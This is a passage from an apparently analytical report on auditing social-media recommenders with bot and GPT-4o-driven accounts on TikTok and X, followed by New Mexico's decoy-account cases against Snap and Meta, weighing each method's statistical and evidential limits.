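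These effects of watching are small, and the team ran most scenarios only once. Control accounts with the same setup were 2% to 28% similar on a stricter measure, the Jaccard index of the videos' hashtags. The choice of measure also affected the location results. On the strict measure, accounts in different countries were roughly a tenth as similar to each other as American control accounts were. On the lenient measure, accounts in different countries were about 65% similar, and American control accounts were 80% to 90% similar.

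The length of the audit mattered too. When accounts watched videos of interest for longer, the share of videos with the chosen hashtags rose steadily. For accounts that liked such videos, the share fell until about video 1,000, then rose above the share for accounts that watched for longer. An auditor who stopped before that rise could have concluded that liking a topic makes it less common.

### What TikTok had on record

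The team then requested the bot accounts' data from TikTok to check whether it had registered the bots' actions. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people request the data a company holds about them. The watch histories matched what the bots had done almost exactly, but the likes and follows were missing for most accounts. They were also missing for non-bot accounts that used only the website, while likes and follows made in the mobile app appeared as expected.

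An auditor may therefore believe an account has sent a signal that TikTok never used. The bot's log records only that it clicked the button. If TikTok ignored these clicks, the audit did not compare watching with liking and following, and its ranking of the three would not apply to the app.

In that case, the accounts that liked random videos would effectively have been extra control accounts, and the 9.06% rise in similarity would be noise. That rise is several times larger than the changes the team attributed to watching. The reversal since 2021 could also have come from a change in how the website handles follows rather than in how the recommender weighs them.

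The GDPR check is inconclusive because the recommender may use data that TikTok leaves out of its responses to data requests. A more direct test would be to take cloned accounts, like the same videos through the website on some and through the app on others, and compare their feeds. Testing the app takes more work than testing the website. *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives* describes an audit that used 21 phones and many factory resets.

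### Banned accounts

TikTok banned five of Mosnar and colleagues' accounts towards the end of the audit. Afterwards the team found that TikTok had banned 15 more, mostly accounts that had only watched videos. The bans came so quickly in Italy that the team could not run the audit there. The team suspected that its proxy servers, which make a connection appear to come from somewhere else, had triggered the bans, because some were not in the country the provider had stated.

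Bans can bias a comparison as well as reduce its sample size. Here, most of the accounts TikTok banned were ones that produced the finding about watch time. If TikTok had identified these accounts as suspicious, it may have shown them different videos before it banned them.

The main text of Pecher and colleagues' 2026 paper reports no bans, but the appendix describes one account that TikTok banned after the first day, when the account's proxy showed the wrong location. The team replaced the account. Most problems arose at login, so the team saved each account's session and logged in as rarely as possible. It also checked the proxy's location before each run.

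### Sixty-eight accounts steered by GPT-4.1

Pecher and colleagues wanted to know whether TikTok gradually moves people towards contested topics, or towards one side of them. They chose flat-earth theory, vaccines, climate change and US politics, with cooking as a neutral comparison. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 steered the accounts and classified each video by topic and stance.

| Accounts | Videos in the seeding phase | Videos they rewarded afterwards |
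|---|---|---|
| 32 | 25 on cooking, then 25 on one side of a contested topic | Cooking and that side of the topic |
| 32 | 25 on one side of a contested topic | Cooking and that side of the topic |
| 4 | 25 on each side of US politics | Both sides of US politics |

In the seeding phase, an account searched for phrases such as "proof earth is flat" and watched, liked and bookmarked suitable results. After a day's pause, it began the interaction phase, spending about an hour a day on the For You page and engaging with matching videos in the same way. The first 64 accounts ran in September 2025 and the last four in January 2026, all through American proxies.

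For the accounts seeded with both cooking and a contested topic, matching videos soon made up about 70% of the feed, but nearly all of them were about cooking. The team repeated the contested part of the seeding after three days, with little effect. Accounts seeded only with a contested topic produced much larger differences between topics. The paper's main text and its appendix give different counts of the videos on each topic:

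| Topic | Main text | Appendix |
|---|---|---|
| US politics | 5,117 | 3,010 |
| Flat earth | 735 | 472 |
| Vaccines | 126 | 121 |
| Climate change | 6 | 3 |

The order is the same in both, but the shares are less certain. According to the main text, politics reached about 60% to 80% of the feed after the first day, but the appendix's totals imply 39% over the whole audit.

The paper describes a "neutralising" drift away from topics prone to misinformation. It argues that popularity can't fully explain the drift, because the most common hashtags for vaccines and US politics had similar totals, about 22 million and 31 million. But the rules the accounts followed probably contributed. Even accounts that had never searched for cooking watched, liked and bookmarked every cooking video they received. Cooking is common on TikTok, and an account in Kaplan and colleagues' audit that skipped everything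 still received 17 cooking videos out of 200. The paper's accounts therefore had many more opportunities to engage with cooking videos than with vaccine videos.

A group that skipped cooking videos would have shown whether the contested topics faded without this competition. But cooking videos probably don't fully explain the decline. In the appendix's count, 94% of the videos shown to the vaccine accounts were about neither cooking nor vaccines, which left plenty of room for more vaccine videos.

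### Results by stance

Accounts seeded with videos supporting flat-earth theory mostly received more videos supporting it. Those seeded with videos debunking it received an average of only eight on the subject in 15 days. Accounts seeded with anti-vaccine videos received an average of two about vaccines, too few to reveal any drift. Accounts on both sides of US politics mainly received videos from their own side, and TikTok did not significantly favour either side.

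The four accounts that rewarded both political sides received mostly left-leaning videos. Their feeds moved from about −0.7 to −0.8 on a scale from −1 (only left-leaning videos) to +1 (only right-leaning videos). If the scale is linear, the left-leaning share rose from 85% to 90%. Pecher and colleagues suggest that political events at the time may have contributed. They also cite an audit from the 2024 presidential campaign in which TikTok pushed accounts towards right-leaning videos, even after the researchers had seeded the accounts with left-leaning ones.

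The team reports a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻²² for the preference in the four mixed accounts. A value that small cannot come from treating each account as one observation, because if each were equally likely to lean left or right, all four would lean left one time in 16. The result is good evidence about what these accounts received during those days, but much weaker evidence of a general political preference at TikTok.

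### From a perfect fan to an ordinary user

Pecher and colleagues' accounts gave TikTok much more consistent signals than most people do. Zannettou and colleagues (2024) studied donated viewing records and found that people do not finish most of the videos they are shown, according to Mosnar and colleagues' summary. People also have more than two interests, and may let a dull video play while doing something else.

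The high figures, such as 60% to 80% for politics, therefore show how much of a topic TikTok shows a nearly perfect fan, and most people interested in politics would probably receive less. The low figures are more informative about ordinary users. If accounts that engage with every suitable climate video receive almost none in 15 days, a person who watches one now and then will probably receive few. This reasoning assumes that a weaker signal of interest never brings more of a topic, and that TikTok did not treat the accounts as bots.

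The policy may also have been less extreme than it seems. Pecher and colleagues used the website, where likes may not reach the recommender. If bookmarks don't either, the accounts' only effective signal was watching matching videos to the end and skipping the rest, which is closer to what an enthusiastic viewer does. The audit can't show whether likes and bookmarks had any effect, because the accounts always performed all three actions together. An auditor could test this by having some accounts watch without liking or bookmarking. Other accounts could finish only some matching videos, at rates taken from donated viewing records, to show how quickly the effect shrinks as the behaviour becomes more ordinary.

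## X: AI agents with fixed personas and altered profiles

Pecher and colleagues' TikTok accounts liked and bookmarked every video that suited them. Early sock puppets on Twitter, which became X in 2023, had nearly the opposite fault. In one audit from spring 2020, eight accounts each followed 55 to 59 others, logged in six times a day and saved the tweets they received, but never reacted to any. A second audit that spring also used eight accounts. One of the two audit teams read at least 15 tweets per session and the other read 50. Neither team had data on how real people used the site.

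Both audits compared Twitter's algorithmic feed, which ranks tweets by predicted engagement, with its chronological feed, which lists tweets from followed accounts, newest first. *Auditing the audits* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2024) examines how much the result of such a comparison depends on the auditor's settings. Volunteers had installed a browser extension that recorded 16.7 million tweets as they appeared on screen, along with 91,129 likes and 20,724 retweets. The researchers used these records to train a model to predict whether a given person would like or retweet a given tweet.

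They then simulated feeds for 6,363 real French accounts that took part in political discussion. Each simulated user logged in once a day for 15 days. The simulation collected the previous 18 hours of posts and retweets from the accounts the user followed, then sorted them once by time and once by the sum of the predicted probabilities of a like and a retweet.

### How the settings changed the simulated audit

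Three-quarters of Twitter users follow more than 150 accounts, and a third follow more than a thousand. Among simulated users who followed only 10 to 100, the median tweet was 2.8 hours old in the chronological feed and 4.8 hours old in the ranked feed. With a realistic spread of followed accounts, the medians were 47 minutes and 4.5 hours. A person who follows a thousand accounts always has fresh tweets waiting, while the ranking picks from the whole 18 hours. An audit whose accounts follow few others will therefore tend to understate what ranking does. (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti state the opposite in one sentence, but their measurements and their discussion support this reading.)

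Short sessions cause the opposite error. The researchers measured the variety of authors by perplexity, the number of equally frequent authors that would give the same variety. With realistic session lengths (a median of 30 tweets), the ranked feed had 30% less variety than the chronological one. An auditor who read only the top ten tweets would have measured a 40% difference.

The political conclusion changed when Bouchaud and Ramaciotti grouped users by their own politics. Across all users, the ranked feed contained 70% more tweets from far-right members of the French parliament than the chronological feed did, and right-wing politicians gained more than left-wing ones. Within each group, though, ranking mostly favoured politicians the users already agreed with. Far-left users received 42% more tweets from Communist members and 31% fewer from President Macron's centrist party. However,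 they also received more from some far-right politicians, apparently because both were hostile to elites.

Counting tweets instead of users could reverse a result. In the ranked feed, 10% fewer far-left users saw at least one tweet from a member of the far-left party LFI, but the total number of such tweets shown to far-left users was 34% higher.

The simulation treats every session as independent, so what a user likes in one session doesn't affect the feed in the next. It can show how the choice of followed accounts or session length biases an audit, but not how the auditor's reactions do. It also leaves out tweets from accounts the user doesn't follow. Its amplification figures ranged from 12% to 108%, below those from Twitter's own experiment, so the directions of these biases are probably more reliable than their sizes.

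### Eighty accounts for one persona

Morosini and colleagues studied the live platform, with its feedback loop intact, by letting AI agents run accounts on X from 5 November 2024, the day of the US presidential election, to 28 November. They wrote 14 personas, each describing a fictional American's age, gender, home, race, education and political outlook. The demographic details followed census figures. The political outlooks came from a Pew Research Center typology that sorts Americans into nine groups, such as "Faith and Flag Conservatives" and "Progressive Left". Eight personas leaned left and six leaned right.

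The persona went into a prompt for GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. For each post on the screen, the software sent the model the text, the author, any image and the numbers of likes, retweets and replies. The model's output determined whether the account liked the post, followed its author, opened the replies or ignored it. The model processed each post with no memory of the previous ones. The prompt therefore serves as the behaviour policy, π, and it stayed the same for every account with that persona.

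The plan was to give each persona 80 accounts and divide them at random into four groups of 20:

| Group | What differed from the persona | How X could detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing | – |
| Location | A different home, usually in another state | IP address |
| Age | A different age bracket | Birth date given at registration |
| Gender | The other gender | Display name |

For example, one persona is a conservative man from Nevada aged 30 to 49. In the group with altered ages, his accounts' birth dates made him 65 or older, but GPT-4o still received the description of the younger man and reacted accordingly.

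Before the audit began, GPT-4o chose accounts to follow from X's page of suggestions. Each audit account was then meant to browse in eight sessions a day of about ten minutes each, four on the algorithmic For You feed and four on the chronological Following feed. Many accounts failed X's verification when the team tried to register them, so only 826 of the planned 1,120 ran, or about 15 per group instead of 20. They ran for an average of 13 days and recorded more than 200,000 exposures to posts.

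### Separating the profile from the behaviour

Let Y be the outcome of interest, such as the share of an account's feed that is political. The effect of changing a visible signal from s₀ to s₁ while the policy stays fixed is

Δπ(s₁, s₀) = E[Y | s₁, π] − E[Y | s₀, π]

E is the average over all possible histories, so Δπ includes the feedback loop's later effects as well as the signal's direct effect.

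Most earlier audits could not estimate Δπ, because the accounts they compared differed in both signals and behaviour. An auditor might, for instance, give a "young" account a young person's profile and a young person's viewing habits. The comparison is then

E[Y | s₁, π₁] − E[Y | s₀, π₀]

Subtracting and adding the missing term E[Y | s₀, π₁], an account with the old signal and the new behaviour, splits this difference into two parts:

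(E[Y | s₁, π₁] − E[Y | s₀, π₁]) + (E[Y | s₀, π₁] − E[Y | s₀, π₀])

The first bracket is the response to the profile, Δπ₁(s₁, s₀), and the second is the response to the behaviour. Suppose, in an invented example, that these are the political shares of four feeds:

| | Profile age 25 | Profile age 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Behaves like a younger user | 10% | 12% |
| Behaves like an older user | 16% | 18% |

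An auditor who runs only the matching combinations finds 10% and 18%, a gap of 8 points. The other two combinations show that the profile accounts for 2 of those points and the behaviour for 6. Without at least one of them, the auditor can't tell whether the platform is responding to people's ages or to what they like.

Real older people usually differ from younger ones in both respects, so the 8-point gap is still useful for describing what the two groups would see. A regulator who suspects the platform of treating people differently because of their age needs the 2-point figure.

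### The algorithmic feed against the chronological feed

Morosini and colleagues first compared each account's For You and Following feeds. Detoxify, an existing program, scored toxicity, and a language model labelled posts as political or polarising. Posts counted as polarising if they set social groups against each other in moral terms. The amplification columns show how much more common, in percent, each type of post was in For You than in Following. The For You shares are calculated from the two published figures.

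| Type of post | Share of Following | Share of For You | Amplification, all accounts | Left-leaning personas | Right-leaning personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | 43.4% | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | 18.4% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | 6.1% | −6.1% | −1.4% | −17.0% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | 5.4% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0% |
| Polarising | 14.0% | 18.5% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |
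| By authors with many followers | 64.5% | 66.7% | +3.4% | −11.0% | +38.4% |

Toxic posts had the largest percentage increase, but their share of the feed rose by only 1.5 percentage points, compared with 5.4 for political posts. The overall changes for left-leaning posts and for authors with many followers were not statistically significant.

On X, left-leaning personas received 22% more right-leaning posts in For You than in Following, while right-leaning personas received 17% fewer left-leaning ones. Morosini and colleagues therefore see a general tilt to the right rather than tailoring to each user's politics. In Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's simulation, by contrast, the apparent advantage of the right largely turned into a preference for each user's own side once they grouped the users.

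The Following feed is an imperfect baseline because it contained only accounts that GPT-4o had picked from X's own suggestions, so X influenced both feeds being compared. For You also draws on accounts the user doesn't follow, so the percentages measure the effect of switching feeds and not of ranking alone. The confidence intervals come from resampling the personas, and they may be too narrow with only eight personas on one side and six on the other.

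### How active the agents were

The prompt told GPT-4o to react to at least one post in five, and it reacted to about 63%. It opened the replies on 57.1% of posts and liked 5.8%, but followed only 13 authors in the whole audit. The French volunteers had liked about 0.5% of the tweets that appeared on their screens, so the agents liked posts roughly ten times as often. The two groups differ in country, date and much else, but those differences can hardly explain a gap this large.

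Opening the replies is the more troubling habit because its meaning is ambiguous. The prompt described it as a way to see what other people thought of a post. An agent playing a liberal might well have opened the replies under a hostile post it disagreed with, and if X counted this as interest, it would have shown the agent more posts like it. This could explain part of the 80% increase in toxic posts for left-leaning personas. Morosini and colleagues saved the model's stated reasons for each action, so they could check how often left-leaning agents opened the replies to toxic posts and why.

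Ignoring a post wasn't neutral either. The browser stayed on each post while GPT-4o decided what to do, so the viewing time depended on the model's speed. X (2026) lists both clicks and "dwell", the time spent on a post, among the reactions that its current For You software predicts.

The published code isn't enough to determine how much any of this mattered in November 2024. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced the code that X released in 2025 backwards from the finished feed. The ranking model predicts 15 kinds of engagement, and the system multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results. But X left out the model, and all 30 weights in the release default to zero. The live system replaces these defaults with values X has not published, so an outsider can't tell which kinds of engagement raise a post's ranking.

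There is some evidence that the agents' reactions did not create the political tilt. On the first day, when the accounts had very little history, For You already contained 30% more right-leaning posts than Following and 22% fewer left-leaning ones. Over the full first week, the figures were 24% more and 6% fewer. If accumulated reactions had produced the tilt, it should have started small and grown.

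Morosini and colleagues use the same daily figures to argue that browsing one feed did not noticeably affect the other. They reason that such spillover would make the feeds more alike and keep reducing the amplification, whereas the estimates barely changed after the first week. This is a weak test because the figures are cumulative and half of the accounts ran for 12 days or fewer, so the estimates for "two weeks" and for the full period use much the same data. Fast spillover would also produce the early decline that they observed, although it would mean that their amplification figures are too low.

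### One changed signal

To study the profile signals, the team calculated each account's daily "lift", the share of a type of post in For You minus its share in Following. Changing a signal made little difference on average across all personas. Two of the 18 estimates had a p-value below 0.05. An older profile raised the lift of toxic posts by 0.8 points, and a more urban location lowered the lift of polarising posts by 1.6 points. Chance alone would be expected to produce about one such result in 18 tests, and neither result was significant after correction for the number of tests. Gender had no significant effect on the lift of any type of post.

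For individual personas, however, 26 of the 252 estimates (14 personas × three signals × six types of post) were significant, about twice the 13 that chance would produce. For each type of post, a joint test also rejected the hypothesis that all the persona effects were zero. Morosini and colleagues conclude that X did respond to the signals, but in opposite directions for different personas, so the effects cancelled out in the average. If they are right, an audit that reports only averages could miss discrimination against a particular group.

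The team calls this part of the analysis exploratory, which seems fair because standard errors based on about 15 accounts per group can be too small, and the joint tests would then reject too easily. The team assigned the groups at random, so it could check this by reshuffling the four group labels among each persona's accounts, using the permutation test that Tschantz and colleagues applied to web advertising. One of the 14 location changes could also serve as a check on noise. It moved a Californian persona to another place in California, but the team's proxy service selected addresses only by state. X therefore had no evident way to tell these accounts from the baseline, and any difference between them should be due to chance.

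Account creation may have disturbed the random assignment. About 22% of the planned baseline accounts never ran, compared with 32% of those in the location group. Morosini and colleagues argue that such failures only reduce their sample size, because all of a persona's accounts follow the same policy. The accounts do follow the same policy, but they used different internet connections, and X may have rejected the more suspicious ones. The gap could also be partly due to chance.

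The lack of a gender effect is hard to interpret because X did not ask for a gender. The design relied on X inferring one from the display name, and the team could not confirm that it did. (In the AdFisher experiments, by contrast, the researchers set the gender on Google's own settings page.) Aras, a developer, writes in the blog post *The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed* that the code X released in 2026 includes a step that guesses a user's gender and can make a fresh guess for a new account. The code doesn't show what X does with the guess. In 2024, X may have ignored the accounts' gender or never inferred it.

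Lift can also hide an effect that reaches both feeds. GPT-4o chose whom to follow from suggestions that X could already have adapted to the account's location. Suppose a Texan IP address leads X to suggest more conservative accounts, so that right-leaning posts rise from 15% to 20% of Following and from 18% to 23% of For You. The share of right-leaning posts is 5 percentage points higher in each feed, but lift stays at 3 points. An auditor would need to analyse each feed separately to find this effect.

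### Do the agent's biases cancel?

GPT-4o doesn't react to posts exactly as people do. Morosini and colleagues argue that this matters less when they compare accounts with the same persona, because the same model runs both groups and its biases cancel out when they subtract one group's results from the other's. In discussing limitations, they correctly narrow this claim to "additive" bias.

Let b(s) be the amount by which the agent's unrealistic behaviour shifts the outcome when the account has signal s:

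E[Y | s, agent] = E[Y | s, realistic] + b(s)

Subtracting the result for s₀ from the result for s₁ gives

Δagent = Δrealistic + b(s₁) − b(s₀)

The bias cancels only if b(s₁) equals b(s₀), meaning that the agent's behaviour shifts both groups by the same amount. The following numbers, which are invented, show the share of some type of post under three policies:

| Policy | Signal s₀ | Signal s₁ | Measured effect |
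|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 10% | 14% | 4 points |
| Over-active, equal shift | 20% | 24% | 4 points |
| Over-active, unequal shift | 20% | 20% | 0 points |

With the equal shift, the agent doubles the baseline account's share, but the audit still measures the signal's effect correctly. With the unequal shift, b falls from 10 points to 6 and the measured effect disappears. This could happen if the platform relies on a birth date only while it has little other data about a user, because an agent that reacts to most posts soon supplies plenty. The auditor would report that the platform ignores age, although it gives ordinary users of one age 4 points more than users of the other. An over-active agent could also exaggerate an effect if a signal brings it a few extra posts and it reacts to each of them.

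The study's results make an unequal shift more plausible. If the response to a signal really varies between personas, it may depend on how an account behaves, and so may also differ between GPT-4o's version of a persona and a real person of that type. The results aren't conclusive, because the personas also received different changes. One persona's age bracket went from 30–49 to 65 or older, while another's went from 50–64 to 30–49.

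A direct test would apply the same change of signal under two prompts, the original and one adjusted so that the agent likes and opens posts about as often as real users do. If the change produced the same difference under both, the agent's excess activity would not be distorting that result; otherwise, the auditor would at least know the direction of the distortion.

The random comparison still measures how X treated these agents. Morosini and colleagues say their method needs only a fixed policy and behaviour realistic enough to trigger personalisation. Those conditions are enough to test whether X can respond to a birth date. To estimate how strongly X responds for ordinary users, an auditor also needs a realistic policy, and probably older accounts, since X may rely more on the profile when an account is new.

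### Checking agents against people

Su, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AuditAgent*, propose a similar approach for a wider range of apps. An auditor demonstrates basic actions such as searching and swiping, and an agent learns to repeat them even when the layout changes. A language model with a set of interests in its memory then decides what to open, like or skip. The agent first builds up a history and afterwards monitors the recommendations. To detect a filter bubble, for example, the system counts recommended items on the chosen topics before (N₁) and after (N₂) the agent has consumed such content, and raises a warning if

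(N₂ − N₁) / M > θ

where M is the total number of items and θ is a threshold set by the auditor. The short paper describes the design and reports no experiment. The formula also has no control account, so a topic that became popular everywhere during the test could trigger the warning. And although the authors describe the agents' behaviour as human-like, they do not compare it with that of real users.

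Other researchers have examined how realistic such agents are away from live human feeds. *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?* (2026) uses a simulated social network to test whether agents respond to things like popularity for the same reasons people do. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) studied Moltbook, a social network whose users are AI agents, and found that popularity and the structure of the network dominated their behaviour. The agents may lack the stable individual tastes that personalisation depends on. In the audit of X, GPT-4o was given the number of likes on every post. If that number influenced it more than it influences people, the 14 personas would have behaved more alike than 14 real people.

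Which agents an auditor keeps also affects realism. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) had 15,000 agents browse simulated Twitter feeds and excluded 1,165 of them from the analysis because they never reacted to anything. Real platforms have many silent readers, so an auditor who removes silent agents will overestimate how much information the average user gives the system.

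The closest human comparison for the live platform is *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025), which analysed the algorithmic and chronological feeds of 806 American Twitter users, collected at the same moments in February 2023. Right-leaning accounts gained more visibility from the algorithm than left-leaning ones, whether the user was a Democrat, a Republican or an independent. This result, from people with their own habits and follow lists, agrees with what the agents found on X 21 months later. It doesn't validate the agents, because the platform changed in between and the two studies measured different things.

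The human data also suggest an explanation for the tilt. In a sample of 376 users balanced between left and right, Elon Musk's account appeared in 94 users' chronological feeds and 179 users' algorithmic feeds. Accounts gained visibility if Musk replied to or reposted them, or if they posted more agitating content. Once Efstratiou and colleagues controlled for these factors and verification status, the advantage of right-leaning accounts disappeared. The analysis is observational, but it is a reason not to read the agents' 23% as proof that X's software rewards right-wing views as such.

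Sock puppets that did not react to posts produced a somewhat different result. Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2024), in *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, ran 120 accounts around the same election and defined their politics by whom they followed. Both left- and right-leaning accounts received more from their own side and less from the other. This doesn't directly contradict the tilt that Morosini and colleagues measured, because the audit covered only posts from accounts the puppets did not follow, for which no chronological baseline exists. The agents' reactions and the baseline could each explain some of the difference.

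Running a silent account and an agent side by side would help separate these explanations. Ideally, both would copy the follow list of a consenting user who shared their own feed over the same days. The auditor could then directly measure how far each account's feed differs from the user's.

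## Snap and Meta in New Mexico: undercover accounts as court evidence

A researcher who doubts a test account can run the test again with a silent account beside it, but this is harder for an investigator whose test is already part of a lawsuit, and the defendant has reason to look for faults in it. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, in December 2023 and Snap, which owns Snapchat, in September 2024. Both suits followed investigations that used decoys, accounts that pose as children. In the Snap case, the two sides disagree about whether a stranger's account approached the decoy or the investigators approached the stranger.

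Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law, protects internet platforms from liability for what their users post. The New Mexico Department of Justice told state legislators that it had deliberately sued Meta over the company's own conduct in designing its products, rather than as a publisher. It took the same approach with Snap. In a case about design, a stranger whom the app introduces to a child is better evidence of harm than one whom an investigator looked up.

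### Two versions of the same test

The state's version comes from the New Mexico Attorney General's *Plaintiff’s Amended Complaint for Abatement and Civil Penalties*, filed on 30 September 2024. An investigator created a Snapchat account for a fictional 14-year-old girl called Heather. The profile first gave her age as 18, and when the investigator changed it to 14, Snapchat made the account private but still recommended it to other users. The investigator used the account to search for 15-year-olds. Within a day, according to the state, the account received a friend request from a stranger with a sexual username, which the investigator accepted. Snapchat then suggested more than 91 other users.

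In its motion to dismiss the case, Snap (2024) called the allegations about who added whom "patently false".

| Event | New Mexico's version | Snap's version | Agreed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating the decoy | An investigator posed as a 14-year-old girl | The same | Yes |
| First connection | Account E added Heather, who had added nobody | Investigators searched for account E and added it | No |
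| Other friend requests | Heather later added at least one account that Snapchat had recommended | Investigators sent many requests, some to accounts with obviously sexual names | Only that Heather added someone |
| Suggestions | More than 91 users followed, including numerous adults who offered or sought explicit content | They did not follow from a stranger's unprompted request | Snap disputes the cause and gives no other number |

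The two versions overlap more than Snap's language suggests. Snap named four accounts, besides account E, that it said the investigators had sent requests to. The state appears to have described two of these as well, and it acknowledged that Heather had added one of them. Snap did not say when the investigators sent the four requests, so they may have come before or after the 91 suggestions. Only Snap's claim about account E directly contradicts the state's order of events.

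The state's wording is not entirely consistent. It wrote that Heather accepted account E's request and, in the next paragraph, that she "added" the account, though it may have meant the same thing by both. According to Snap, the state had already corrected some allegations in the original complaint after the company pointed out errors. The Associated Press, reporting on that original complaint in ABC News' *New Mexico attorney general sues company behind Snapchat alleging child sexual extortion*, wrote that Heather had "found and exchanged messages with" accounts that had explicit names.

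### Signals the decoy sent

Heather's searches raise a similar problem. The state reported that Snapchat blocked some searches for terms associated with child sexual abuse material, but not others. When Heather then typed "teen", Snapchat recommended accounts whose names suggested that they traded such material. The state inferred that the algorithm had identified what she was looking for, "even though she used no sexually explicit language". But she had already made the explicit searches. If Snapchat's search function takes earlier searches into account, the results for "teen" may partly be a carry-over effect. They are still troubling results for an account registered to a 14-year-old, but they do not establish that searching for "teen" alone would have produced them.

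The decoy's username was also a visible signal. It combined a sexual word with her age, so an adult looking for such accounts could have found it by name. Even if account E sent the first request, then, the state's description leaves open whether Snapchat recommended Heather to the account's owner or the owner searched for her.

### What one friend changes

Snapchat suggests new friends through a feature called Quick Add. Its exact formula is not public, but a standard way to recommend friends is to count how many friends two people already share:

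score(u, v) = |N(u) ∩ N(v)|

N(u) is the set of user u's friends, and the score is the number of friends u and v share. A new account has no friends, so everyone scores 0 and the software has to rely on other information, such as phone contacts or searches. Once the account has one friend, that friend's friends score 1 and everyone else still scores 0, so the first connection determines the whole ranking.

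Suppose, in an invented example, that account E has 150 other friends, 90 of whom trade explicit pictures. If the software suggests 50 of the 150 at random, Heather can expect 30 of them to be traders. If her first friend had instead been a classmate with 150 other friends, only one of whom traded such pictures, the expected number of traders among the 50 suggestions would have been about 0.33. A real system combines many signals, so the difference would probably be smaller.

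The formula has no term for who sent the friend request. Once Heather and account E are friends, it gives the same suggestions in the state's version as in Snap's. (A system that also used searches could treat the two differently, because in Snap's version the investigators had looked for account E.) The dispute is therefore mainly about how likely a child is to make such a connection in the first place. If "exposed" means receiving suggestions like Heather's, the probability for an average child is

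P(exposed) = P(connected) × P(exposed | connected) + P(not connected) × P(exposed | not connected)

Suppose that exposure is 90% likely for a child who makes a connection like the one with account E, and 1% likely for any other child. If one child in 1,000 makes such a connection, 1.1% of all children are exposed. If one in ten does, the figure is 9.9%. Investigators who make the connection themselves can learn about the 90% figure, but not about how many children would do the same.

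### Two readings of the result

Even if Snap were right about account E, the state could argue that it doesn't matter who sent the first request. Snapchat had Heather's stated age and had used it to make her account private. A safe system would not offer dozens more such contacts to a child who already had one. Some children accept strangers' requests or send requests they shouldn't, so a safeguard that protects only cautious children is inadequate.

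The state also cited a case that involved no decoy. It said Quick Add had introduced an 11-year-old girl in New Mexico to a man who sexually assaulted her. He pleaded guilty in October 2023 and was sentenced to 18 years in prison. If the state is right about how they met, Quick Add can lead to such contact without an investigator's help, although one case can't show how often it does.

Snap can reply that the test shows nothing about a child who sends no requests and makes no such searches. The company took the state's central accusation to be that Snapchat had connected a new minor's account to illicit ones "without any affirmative steps by the user". It also said it makes minors hard for strangers to find. If Snap's version is correct, the investigators approached the strangers themselves and so did not test that protection.

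Snap's reply is strong against the claim that Heather "did not add any users", but weak as a defence of the suggestions that followed. The state could have avoided much of the dispute by presenting the decoy as a test of what Snapchat does after a child connects with a dangerous account.

The state would then have needed other evidence of how often children meet such accounts. It cited Snap's own 2022 research, in which 35% of teenage girls and 30% of teenage boys reported unwanted contact. Early in the complaint, the state described this as contact on Snapchat, but it later explained that the survey asked 500 teenagers in each of six countries about their online experiences in general. The survey is evidence that unwanted contact is common online, but it doesn't measure how often it happens on Snapchat or what part the recommender plays.

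### The ruling on Snap's motion

The court denied Snap's motion in April 2025, according to the attorney general's announcement in Legal Newsline, *Attorney General Raúl Torrez Secures Major Legal Victory Against Snap Inc* (2025). The ruling let the case go forward but did not settle who had added whom, because a judge deciding such a motion asks whether the facts in the complaint could support a legal claim if they were true, and tests those facts later.

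Snap's formal arguments were legal, including that New Mexico's courts had no jurisdiction over it, that the claims violated the First Amendment and that Section 230 barred them. Snap put its version of the friend requests in the introduction, where it could damage the state's credibility but was not a separate ground for dismissal. Snap continued to deny the allegations after the ruling, according to New Mexico Political Report's *Social media company accused of easing exploitation*.

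### New Mexico v. Meta

The state's 2023 investigation of Meta also used decoys posing as children. In the resulting complaint, quoted in KANW's *New Mexico v. Meta civil trial over child exploitation* (2026), the state accused the company of failing to stop "damaging sexual material and sexual propositions delivered to children". It alleged that Facebook and Instagram sent the decoys explicit images even when the supposed child had expressed no interest.

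An account that receives such images without showing interest would avoid the main objection to the Snap test. But a lack of interest needs careful proof on a system optimised for engagement. A decoy that never searches for explicit material may still open it when it appears, or stay on it long enough to take a screenshot, and the platform can count either as a reaction. To support the allegation, the state would need to show what each decoy did before the first explicit image arrived, and how it reacted to that image before the next one.

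Meta called the investigation ethically compromised. Even if that objection is justified, it doesn't establish whether a decoy had shown interest before the images came, which a court could learn from the accounts' activity records.

### What the jury decided

The jury trial ran from 2 February to 24 March 2026 and concerned New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act, a consumer protection law. The jurors found that Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health and hidden what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its services, according to an Associated Press report carried by DRG News (2026). JURIST's *US state court fines Meta for violating New Mexico consumer protection law* (2026) reported that the claims Meta lost included enabling child sexual exploitation and making false statements about children's safety.

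The First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) explains how the jury arrived at the penalty. The judge had told the jurors to count the people under 18 in New Mexico who used the platform because nobody had properly informed them of the alleged risks, or who would not have used it if they had known. The jury counted 75,000 violations and chose the maximum penalty for each:

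75,000 × $5,000 = $375 million

Instagram had 195,453 monthly users aged 13 to 17 in New Mexico in March 2024, so 75,000 is equivalent to about 38% of them. The jury's count was meant to represent real young people, so it could not have come from decoy accounts, however many there were.

The verdict by itself neither validates nor discredits the decoy method. The jury had to decide whether Meta's conduct and statements broke the law, which it could do without deciding whether the decoys had behaved like real children. The decoy evidence may have persuaded some jurors, but a jury doesn't explain how much weight it gave to each piece of evidence.

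### What the judge relied on

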